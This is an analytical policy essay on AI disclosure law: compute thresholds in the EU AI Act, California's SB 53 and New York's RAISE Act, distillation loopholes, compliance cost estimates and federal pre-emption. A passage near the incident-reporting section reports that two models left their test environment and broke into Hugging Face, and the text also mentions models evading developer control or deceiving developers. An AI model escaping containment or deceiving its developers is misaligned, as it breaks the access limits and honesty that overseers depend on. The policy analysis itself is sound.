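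Firms that adapt someone else's model rarely take on these duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change is significant, which the Commission takes to mean that it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far more than an ordinary business would use for fine-tuning.

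### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act set their training compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, used the same figure for its reporting threshold. A company that trains a model above this threshold is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

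AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. None of this describes how dangerous the model might be. Smaller developers must disclose danger only by reporting critical safety incidents to the state.

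A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

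A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it secures the model. California lets the developer choose its own capability thresholds and safeguards, but a developer that doesn't follow its published framework breaks the law.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes nearly identical frameworks and reports in New York, which can enforce its law from January 2027. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against California's 15 days. It also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them every two years and to help pay for the new oversight office. Only California's law protects employees who report problems. (The comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* assigns the risk summaries to all frontier developers,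 but California's text and Morrison Foerster's account of New York's law limit them to large ones.)

| Tier | Test | Disclosed to the public | Disclosed to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | About 10^23 operations, as a guide | Summary of training content | Technical documentation for authorities on request; information for firms that build on the model |
| EU: systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25, or designated by the Commission | Little more | Notification, risk information and serious incidents, to the AI Office |
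| California and New York: frontier developer | A model above 10^26 | Basic facts about each new model | Critical safety incidents, to the state |
| California and New York: large frontier developer | Also over $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework and risk summaries | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, to the state |

The EU therefore learns more about models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which the two states do not cover. Above 10^26 FLOP, the American public receives more information about large companies' models than the EU requires any company to publish.

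### Why revenue replaced spending in New York

The version of the Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 placed the heaviest duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Governor Hochul signed the Act that December with agreed amendments that replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The change was meant to align the two states' rules, because companies that operate nationally had objected to meeting two different sets. The Future of Privacy Forum does not argue that revenue is the better measure.

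The two tests can classify the same company differently. The spending test would have covered a start-up that raises $2 billion and spends half of it on training but has hardly any customers. Under the revenue test, that start-up stays in the lower tier and publishes no risk summary. By contrast, a retailer with $10 billion in sales would be a large developer once it trained one model above 10^26, even if it earned nothing from AI.

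A company's revenue shows how easily it can bear c in the inequality p × h > c, but it does not measure risk or change h, the size of the possible harm. SB 53's preamble openly states the aim of tracking the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a start-up with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations may well be at the frontier, and a theft of that model would be as dangerous as a theft from Google.

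### What the count leaves out

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, weakens the link between compute and capability. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^26 operations training a model with one trillion parameters, then uses it to generate one trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model. Generating the text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 in total. If the text stays private, the EU guidelines require the company to count those operations towards the smaller model, but not the 5 × 10^26 spent training the larger model, which made the text so good. With 7 × 10^24 operations of its own training, the smaller model would total 9 × 10^24, below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

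SB 53's definition does not mention distillation. New York's first definition covered models that a company distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the amended definition includes only a model's original training and later modifications.

Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts. In such a case, a model well below the EU's threshold could perform like one above California's.

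Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time companies began building reasoning models. Companies also expanded reinforcement learning in the same months, so this finding does not isolate the effect of the compute used to run models. Reinforcement learning counts as training, so a training-compute threshold would capture that part of the gain.

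Legislators could not easily include the compute used to run a model in the threshold. It depends on what customers ask and how much they pay, so nobody knows the total before release, and the same model can use little compute for one customer and a lot for another. Ansari surveys twenty ways to govern models in use and finds commercial technology for fifteen of them, but none would withstand a determined government that runs the model itself.

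The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed compute threshold would then miss a model as capable as those it covers now. If training efficiency has improved faster since 2023, that will happen sooner.

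Many disclosure duties begin only when a company releases a model, so they may not cover a model the company keeps for itself, even if training it took enormous compute. The AI Act's duties mostly depend on putting a model on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model only for AI research could argue that this exception covers the model.

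California's rules partly cover models used only inside the company. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. A large frontier developer must address internal use in its public framework and, normally every three months, send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to produce either document, so it could run a very capable model internally and disclose nothing unless a critical safety incident occurred.

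### A fixed line and a moving frontier

Even if compute tracked capability perfectly, legislators would have to keep raising the threshold. In 2023, only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that figure by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

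The EU presumes that a model belongs in its systemic-risk tier if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission interprets this as a level that rises over time. As the most advanced models improve, the presumption fits that definition less well, and more of the models above the threshold should be able to rebut it.

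Under a relative threshold, the provider of a model that could help someone build a weapon can argue for leaving the tier when a competitor releases a better model, even though its own model is still dangerous. A relative threshold does keep the number of regulated models manageable. Kumar and Manning found that setting it at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a fairly stable 14 to 16 new models a year. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, not how it compares with other models, and as training becomes more efficient, models below either a relative or a fixed threshold will become capable enough to be dangerous. This is a reason to lower the threshold, although a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it.

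In the EU, the pressure has been to raise the compute threshold, which the Commission can change through a delegated act, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still had not committed to one by April 2026.

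California's system is slower but more regular. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The preamble to SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

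### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept most of these objections but still defend the thresholds. They argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, then use other evidence, such as tests of a model's capabilities, to decide which safeguards it needs. The filter can be crude as long as it misses few dangerous models and those it wrongly catches can be exempted without much trouble.

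Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on the weaknesses of the alternatives. A capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. The number of users is unknown until after release. Developers already track compute, and outsiders can partly check it against the developers' chips. Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold tends to spare universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler expect governments to revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient or the risks become better understood.

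Ansari's strongest claim is that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. This is true, but a filter needs only a reasonable correlation between compute and capability. Ansari would also keep compute thresholds for initial screening.

The defence fits the actual laws less well. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations immediately takes on the full systemic-risk duties and must comply with them even while arguing that they should not apply. California and New York give a company no way to show that its model above 10^26 operations is harmless. The EU can at least designate a model that the compute threshold missed, which neither state can do.

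*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, compares possible thresholds by when a company can tell whether it is covered, how easily the relevant property can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's properties, or its impact after release. The report considers compute the most attractive measure of cost at present but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also cautions that the right choice depends on what the duty is meant to achieve.

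SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider these same three questions in its yearly review. Revenue is a good measure by these criteria because a company knows its revenue for the previous year, and anyone can look it up if the company's shares are publicly traded. But the report expressed scepticism about generic properties of developers, because a small company can build a powerful model. The legislature followed the report's advice to combine compute with another measure, but it chose revenue, which gives regulators no information about the model.

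Sorting models by training compute and company size may be an acceptable compromise for the notices and summaries in SB 53. A threshold used to decide which models a company could release would need to correspond much more closely to how dangerous the models are.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law should identify the companies at the frontier, for example by their yearly spending on AI research and development, and regulate how those companies work. They compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, where supervisors look at the whole firm rather than at one product.

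They argue in part that a single model is becoming a poor unit for regulation. A company updates its models constantly, distils one from another and combines several in one product, so someone has to decide each time whether the result is a new model. The EU already faces this problem. Its guidelines treat everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model because regulators could not find a clear boundary. If rules instead applied to companies based on their AI spending, a company that spends billions would stay covered whichever training method works best.

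Many risks also arise from how a company behaves. The security of its servers, its use of unreleased models and its treatment of employees who raise concerns affect all its models, so a report on one released product is not a natural place to disclose these practices.

A spending test will miss a small, efficient developer, such as a company with 50 employees that distils a dangerous model for $20 million, for the same reason a compute test would. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, although the law can add affiliates' spending together, as California's does for revenue. Somebody still has to set the threshold and revise it.

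California's law already focuses more on companies than its compute threshold suggests. A large developer writes one framework covering all its frontier models, including those it uses internally, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. The threshold of 10^26 operations mainly determines which companies must write one. A model-level threshold still makes sense for information that differs between models, such as test results, while a company-level threshold suits information about security and management.

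### Who is above the lines, and what they have published

Public counts of models above the compute thresholds are rough and contradict each other. Epoch AI, which tracks AI training, counted more than 30 models above 10^25 in June 2025. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* credits Epoch with a count of only 12 in April 2026. The same publisher's *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* credits Epoch with more than 30 a month later. The 12 may refer to a narrower group of models. The true number by December is probably well above 30, since Bertuzzi reported in April that tens more would soon cross the threshold.

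Probably hundreds of models have used more than 10^23 operations in training, because even a model with only 600 million parameters, one of the EU's examples, took 1.3 × 10^23. Far fewer exceed 10^26. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first. Probably only a handful of companies so far have both a model above 10^26 and $500 million in revenue. New York will have to publish a list of the large developers that file statements with its new office, and that list should provide the first official count.

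Counting models by training compute is difficult because companies keep that figure secret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 major developers on 100 indicators of openness. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were least open about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release.

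The fall in scores overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies they had never scored before. Still, an average of 40 is low. The scores predate both SB 53 and the EU's power to fine model providers, so the next edition will be a better test of whether the laws work.

Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had to publish its framework, and the dispute shows how important the framework's wording is.

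In the EU, providers must publish training summaries for models released since August 2025. Summaries for older models are due by August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce any of the duties on model providers until 2 August 2026, but it can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

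Almost no incident reports are public. California will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest, and New York a year later. The definitions of an incident are also narrow. In California, even the theft of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

An episode in July 2026 shows what such definitions can miss. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk. Under California's law, a developer would probably not have to report a break-in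 that injured nobody and did modest damage, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

The US federal government may still replace the state laws. A federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state law on the same subject, but Congress has not passed one for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what the Trump administration has tried instead. A December 2025 executive order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in a March 2026 framework the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

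None of these repeals SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do so. The executive order can still pressure states, because it withholds some broadband funding from those whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July with bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes another tiered design, in which duties such as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports depend on the developer's size. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that an earlier House draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

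The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate deployers and protect minors. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist mostly of risk transparency and incident reporting requirements. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

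Democrats will control the House from January, and the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants it to set only a minimum standard. Under her 19 November plan, the bill would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. That could be hard to apply to laws with several parts. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but California's law, unlike New York's, protects whistleblowers, so a court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual duties.

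## What disclosure costs and who pays

Companies that object to disclosure laws usually cite the cost. Estimates for the EU range from a few hundred euros for a chatbot notice to €400,000 for a small firm's first high-risk product. Both figures come from one 2021 study and differ so much because they count different things.

### Where the money goes

A company must first work out which risk tier its system is in, and it pays for this, mostly in staff time and legal advice, even if it has no further obligations. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that, in a panel of small firms consulted in autumn 2025, 30% reported uncertainty about which digital rules applied to them under the AI Act, while 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated requirements.

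Writing the documents usually takes longer. Engineers have to record how they chose the training data and tested the system, and someone has to turn their notes into text that an inspector or a customer can follow. The company must also keep the documents current, because the error rates in them may no longer be right each time it retrains the system.

Some products also need an outside check. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that a notified body would charge €3,000 to €7,500 to review one product's documents. They did not estimate the value of the sales a company loses while it waits for the certificate, which could easily exceed the fee.

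The loss of trade secrets is the hardest cost to estimate. The 2021 study includes 13 hours of work for protecting confidential information, but nothing for the loss if a competitor learns something useful. Part of that loss is the competitor's gain, so the company loses more than society does, although companies may invest less if they expect to lose their secrets. Companies avoid most of this cost if they give the information to a regulator in a confidential file instead of publishing a summary.

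Taxpayers usually pay for the regulator's work. The European Commission estimated that its AI Office would need 53 more staff to supervise AI systems built on general-purpose models and run a test environment for companies. It estimated that having each member state supervise these systems itself would take at least 117 staff.

Most of a company's disclosure costs are fixed, because they depend on the system, not the number of customers. If a technical file costs €30,000, a company with 1,000 customers spends €30 per customer on it, and a company with ten customers spends €3,000.

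Renda and colleagues calculated the first-year cost of a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, for a firm that starts without one. They treated about half of the set-up costs as fixed and assumed the rest rose with the number of employees. A firm of ten people would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000, or about €18,000 to €25,000 per employee. A firm of 100 would pay €264,000 to €401,000, or about €2,600 to €4,000 per employee. The largest fixed cost is one full-time person to oversee compliance, at €62,400 a year.

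### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them high-risk. A basic notice costs €2,000, a full technical file costs €30,000, and classifying a system costs €1,000. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full file for every system | 1,000 × €30,000 | €30 million |
| Tiers: classify every system, notice for all, full file for high-risk systems | €1 million + €2 million + €3 million | €6 million |
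| Basic notice for every system | 1,000 × €2,000 | €2 million |

Tiering costs a fifth as much as requiring full files from everyone. But classifying the 900 systems outside the high-risk tier costs €900,000. Each of their providers pays €3,000 instead of €2,000, and the public learns nothing more about those systems.

The result depends on s, the share of systems that are high-risk. Tiering costs €3,000 + €30,000 × s per system, so it is cheaper than requiring full files for every system when s is below 90%. If 18% of systems were high-risk, the lowest share consistent with appliedAI's sample of business systems, tiering would cost €8.4 million. At 58%, the highest share consistent with the sample, it would cost €20.4 million.

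Classification adds more to the cost of each full file when the high-risk tier is small. The added cost is €1,000 ÷ s, where s is the share of systems that are high-risk, so it is €10,000 per file when 10% of systems are high-risk and €100,000 when 1% are. A rule meant to catch a few systems among many therefore needs a very cheap test. This is a practical argument for using training compute as the test, since developers track it anyway.

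Tiering costs €4 million more than requiring basic notices for all systems, and it produces 100 full files. The extra cost is worthwhile only if each file prevents at least €40,000 of harm on average, before counting the harm from systems placed in the wrong tier.

Reviewing the files also takes time. Renda and colleagues used 15 hours as a benchmark for an outside review. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 files would take nearly eight people a year, while one person could review 100 in that time. A regulator that receives 1,000 files but has staff to review only 100 will leave most of them unread.

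### The forecast of 2021

Renda and colleagues worked for the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, all hired by the Commission. They used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating administrative burdens. It breaks each duty into activities such as checking data or holding meetings, assigns a time to each, and multiplies the total by an hourly wage.

They assumed a typical AI system worth €170,000 and a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. Industry experts at their workshops thought that wage too low for AI specialists. The estimate for a company that did none of the required work already was €29,277:

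| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users, authorities and affected people | €3,627 |
| Human oversight, plus €500 for extra data | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |

Only the second and third rows are mainly about disclosure, and together they come to about €8,000, or 27% of the €29,277 total. Most of the money goes toward making and checking the system. Treating the total as the cost of transparency therefore overstates that cost more than threefold, although a company cannot honestly document tests it has not paid for.

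In the study's tables, telling people that they are dealing with a machine takes 615 minutes, or about €330. Telling them that a system helps make a decision about them costs about €290. If these figures are roughly right, the €2,000 figure for a notice in the invented example is too high, and a uniform notice is even cheaper relative to the alternatives than the example suggests.

The estimate has two weaknesses that matter for comparing companies. It makes compliance costs proportional to a system's value, so bringing a €20,000 system into compliance would cost only about €3,400. This helps in estimating the total cost to the economy, but it leaves out the fixed costs that hurt small firms. Renda and colleagues also call the €29,277 an annual cost but multiply it by each year's new spending on AI, so it is unclear whether a provider would pay it once or every year.

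They then projected costs for the whole EU under two policies. Using the higher forecast of AI spending and deducting what companies already do, they estimated that covering every AI system would cost €7.3 billion in 2025. Covering only high-risk systems would cost €726 million, plus €727 million for outside assessments. The €726 million is a tenth of the cost of covering everything because the projection assumed that a tenth of AI would be high-risk. That figure includes no costs for providers of the other nine-tenths, who would still have to check that they are exempt.

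### How 17% became €31 billion

For a provider with none of the required practices in place, the compliance cost of €29,277 is 17% of the €170,000 cost of one high-risk system. After deducting the cost of existing practices, the study's estimate for 2025 was €18,629, or 11%.

The 17% figure soon took on a wider meaning. The headline of DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* described it as a share of total AI investment costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then published *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, in which its analyst Benjamin Mueller forecast that the law would also reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

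The €31 billion is close to the €31.3 billion total of the 2021 study's highest projections for 2021 to 2025. Those projections are based on the assumptions that the rules cover every AI system in the EU and that no company already does any of the required work. When only high-risk systems are counted, the cost of work companies already do is subtracted, and the cost of outside assessments is added, the study's figures for the same five years total €4.4 billion.

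CEPS (2021) replied that Mueller had counted far too much of the economy as high-risk. In education, for example, the high-risk list covered only systems that assess students or help decide who is admitted.

Mueller's other figure, up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk product, is harder to dismiss. It corresponds to the top of the study's range for a 100-person firm building a quality management system from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff objected that including this cost was misleading because most companies making AI already have such a system. An official also told Tech Monitor that the claim was false.

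The Commission's objection is fair for a medical device maker but less so for a start-up, which may have no such system and must build one if its product is high-risk. Even so, €400,000 is too high for most of the Act's listed uses. The study's figures come from one expert at Philips, who based them on medical devices, and include tens of thousands of euros for outside audits. A firm that sells recruitment software does not need those audits because it assesses itself.

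Mueller told ITIF that the dispute depended on what fraction of systems would be high-risk, and he was right about this. The German MEP Axel Voss questioned the 10% assumption too. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), he called for Parliament to carry out a substitute assessment because the draft defined high-risk systems so broadly. If the true share were 30%, the €4.4 billion estimate would roughly triple but still be less than half of €31 billion. The €31 billion figure was nonetheless back in a headline in March 2026, in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

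### The Commission's figures for the Omnibus

When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it admitted that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of its provisions did not yet apply. It relied instead on its 2021 impact assessment, where it had estimated a maximum of around €10,000 per high-risk system for companies that follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

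Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a higher cost estimate to the Commission, of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system already subject to product safety rules. The AI chapter of the Commission's 2025 document, which sets out its cost estimates for the Omnibus, does not contain this range. Until someone identifies the range's origin, it is safer to cite €10,000 and €3,000 to €7,500 as the Commission's figures.

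The European Commission forecast that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Very little of this had to do with disclosure. More than half would come from ending companies' duty to train their staff in AI, which the Commission valued at €223 million. Under the final law, companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level.

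Another €68 million to €204 million in savings came from postponing the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. The estimate relies on a September 2025 survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Only 44 responded, and nearly half had more than 750 employees. Asked how much more compliance would cost without standards, 20% said at least 80% more, 13% said 50% to 80%, and 27% said 20% to 50%. The Commission's average of 34% works out only if the remaining 40%, who gave no figure, expected no increase. Excluding them, the average would be about 57%, so the Commission may have underestimated the saving for each year of delay. But it also listed the saving as recurring, when it should end once the standards are ready.

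Abolishing registration for systems that qualify for an exemption would have saved €148,500 a year across the EU. The Commission assumed that an entry takes two and a half hours and costs €100. AllMind's *EU Digital Omnibus Timelines Clarify Compliance Outlook for High-Risk AI Systems* reports that legislators restored registration in the final negotiations. At €100 per firm, registration was a cheap way to let outsiders see which systems providers have exempted. The legal analysis behind the exemption surely costs much more, but the Commission did not estimate that cost.

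### What is known about actual spending

Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost, because they do not begin until December 2027. Respondents to the survey of early adopters instead reported what they had already spent on staff training. About 36% put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, 17% at €10,000 to €50,000, and 8% at more than €100,000.

Industry groups expect much higher costs for high-risk products. A 2025 study by the German AI Association, cited in the Parliament Magazine article, puts annual operating costs at €300,000, of which more than €200,000 is for certification and €100,000 for staff. Like the €400,000 figure, this would be a poor guide to costs for the many providers who can assess themselves.

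The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the strictest duties then under discussion for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The Future Society, a non-profit, was campaigning for stricter rules, so it had as much reason to find a low cost as Mueller had to find a high one. But the range is plausible, because documentation costs rise far more slowly than chip costs as models get larger.

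Official US figures are hard to compare with these. The $1.55 billion that the government expects to save by cutting health software rules covers much more than disclosure, and the forecast comes from the agency that wanted the cuts.

### Relief for smaller companies

The EU offers relief to small and medium-sized firms, broadly those with fewer than 250 employees, and now also to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both definitions also limit turnover or assets. The EU explains in the Omnibus recitals that small mid-caps struggle with paperwork much as smaller firms do, and that a growing company would otherwise face the rules for large enterprises as soon as it outgrew the smaller category.

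Small mid-caps can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The European Commission assumed this would cut the €8,000 cost of documents and information by a quarter, saving each company €2,000 per high-risk system. It expected 1,250 companies to benefit. But it also assumed that 41% of the 38,000 small mid-caps use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that a tenth of those developers are in the high-risk tier, which makes about 520. The Commission seems to have reached 1,250 by leaving out the 41%.

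It also proposed letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system that was previously open only to firms with fewer than ten employees. It estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit. The simpler system is probably worth more to a start-up than the shorter form, since quality management makes up most of the €400,000.

The lower cap on fines makes the largest difference on paper. For most breaches, a firm with a turnover of €4 million faces a maximum fine of €120,000 (3% of turnover) instead of €15 million.

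However, a small firm's system can do as much harm as a large one's. If the 40-person firm sold its CV-ranking tool to 200 employers that each screen 5,000 applicants a year, the tool would help judge a million applicants a year. A bank with 50,000 employees that built a similar tool for its own hiring would affect far fewer. Headcount and revenue are therefore poor guides to how many people a product could hurt.

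This objection is much stronger against laws that exempt small companies from a duty, as California and New York do below $500 million in revenue, than against the EU's relief. Under EU rules, the CV tool remains high-risk even if its provider is small, and job applicants will get the same notice. The simplified file may contain less detail for an inspector, but this matters only if the form omits facts needed to judge the system.

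The fine cap is more doubtful. For a firm with a turnover below about €980,000, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover is less than the €29,277 that the 2021 study estimated for full compliance. If the fine were the only sanction, such a firm could save money by breaking the law. But authorities can also order a system off the market, which would hurt a company with a single product far more than a fine.

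### Do heavy duties protect big companies?

The argument that disclosure duties entrench large companies starts from fixed costs. Suppose again that a file costs €30,000, and that a large seller has 1,000 customers and a small one has ten. The large seller can recover the cost by charging each customer €30 more. If the small seller has to match that price, it loses €2,970 on each customer. It may leave the market, and other small sellers may never enter. Some of Renda and colleagues' interviewees said they might avoid regulated AI altogether to escape the costs. Firms can also redesign a product to keep it out of the tier.

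Most forecasts cannot test this argument because they only add up compliance costs. In its modelling of AI regulation, the UK government points out that such totals miss any disproportionate effect on small firms and any costs that companies pass on to consumers.

The closest evidence comes from older laws. A review of research on the EU's data protection law, published by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that the law raised formal privacy standards at a significant and uneven economic cost, and that legal interpretation was an important expense. This supports the first step of the argument, that the burden falls unevenly. But data protection law restricts how companies may use data as well as requiring notices, so disclosure alone would probably have a smaller effect.

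The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025) reports that small and medium-sized firms make up 90% of Europe's 38,000 medical device manufacturers, so a heavily regulated market can still have many small sellers. But it also attributes high compliance costs among those firms, and fewer devices on the market, to the current rules. It finds that some duties are disproportionate for lower-risk devices, so a law with risk tiers can still overburden the lower ones.

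The entrenchment argument is weak for the largest AI models. If compliance costs about 1% of the investment in a model, a new competitor's main obstacle is the price of chips. Uniform notices also do little to protect incumbents, since almost any company can afford €330. The argument is strongest for products such as recruitment software, where a few engineers can build a competitive tool but a full file could cost a large part of their first year's revenue. It is also a stronger objection to requiring full files for every system than to tiers, which spare small firms whose products are not high-risk.

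Some disclosure helps small firms compete. A start-up that builds on another company's model needs to know how that model works, and testing it would cost more than reading the developer's disclosure. This may be one reason Europe's association of small digital firms wanted duties on foundation models in 2023. Standard documentation may also help a little-known seller by letting a hospital or employer compare its product with a famous brand's.

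Governments can reduce fixed costs without reducing what the public learns. At a workshop for the 2021 study, some participants suggested platforms through which small firms could share the cost of quality management, and others pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for such firms. Either measure would help the ten-person firm more than a shorter form, which would save it perhaps €2,000 out of a first-year bill of at least €177,000.

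## How firms avoid the higher tier

A company that would face high compliance costs in the higher tier can stay out by changing its product, describing the product differently, or giving the regulator false information. Economists have long measured such responses to rules that take effect at a certain number of employees or dollar amount. AI laws have produced little evidence so far, apart from a New York City law on hiring software.

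### The incentive at a threshold

Suppose that duties cost a company K more once its size exceeds a threshold T. Size could mean employees, revenue or training compute. Suppose also that without this extra cost, the company's profit would be highest at some size above T. The company will still stay at T if the profit it gives up by doing so is less than K.

A common simplification is that the lost profit grows with the square of the distance between x and T:

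lost profit = (b/2) × (x − T)²

Here b is the curvature of profit, or how sharply profit falls as the company moves away from its preferred size. Setting the lost profit equal to K gives the largest x at which a company still stays at the threshold:

x = T + √(2K/b)

With b = 2 and K = 100, the square root is 10. A company that would have chosen T + 9 loses 81 by staying at T but saves 100, so it stays. A company that would have chosen T + 11 would lose 121, so it grows and accepts the duties. Every company that would have landed less than 10 units above T is now exactly at T, which creates a spike at the threshold, called bunching by economists, and a gap just above it.

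The curvature, b, matters as much as the cost. If b falls from 2 to 0.02, firms that would otherwise be as much as 100 units above T stay at T. A firm that must turn away customers to stay small has a high b, while one that can leave the tier by rewording a brochure has a b close to zero. Tests that depend on a firm's own description should therefore cause more avoidance than tests of something expensive to change.

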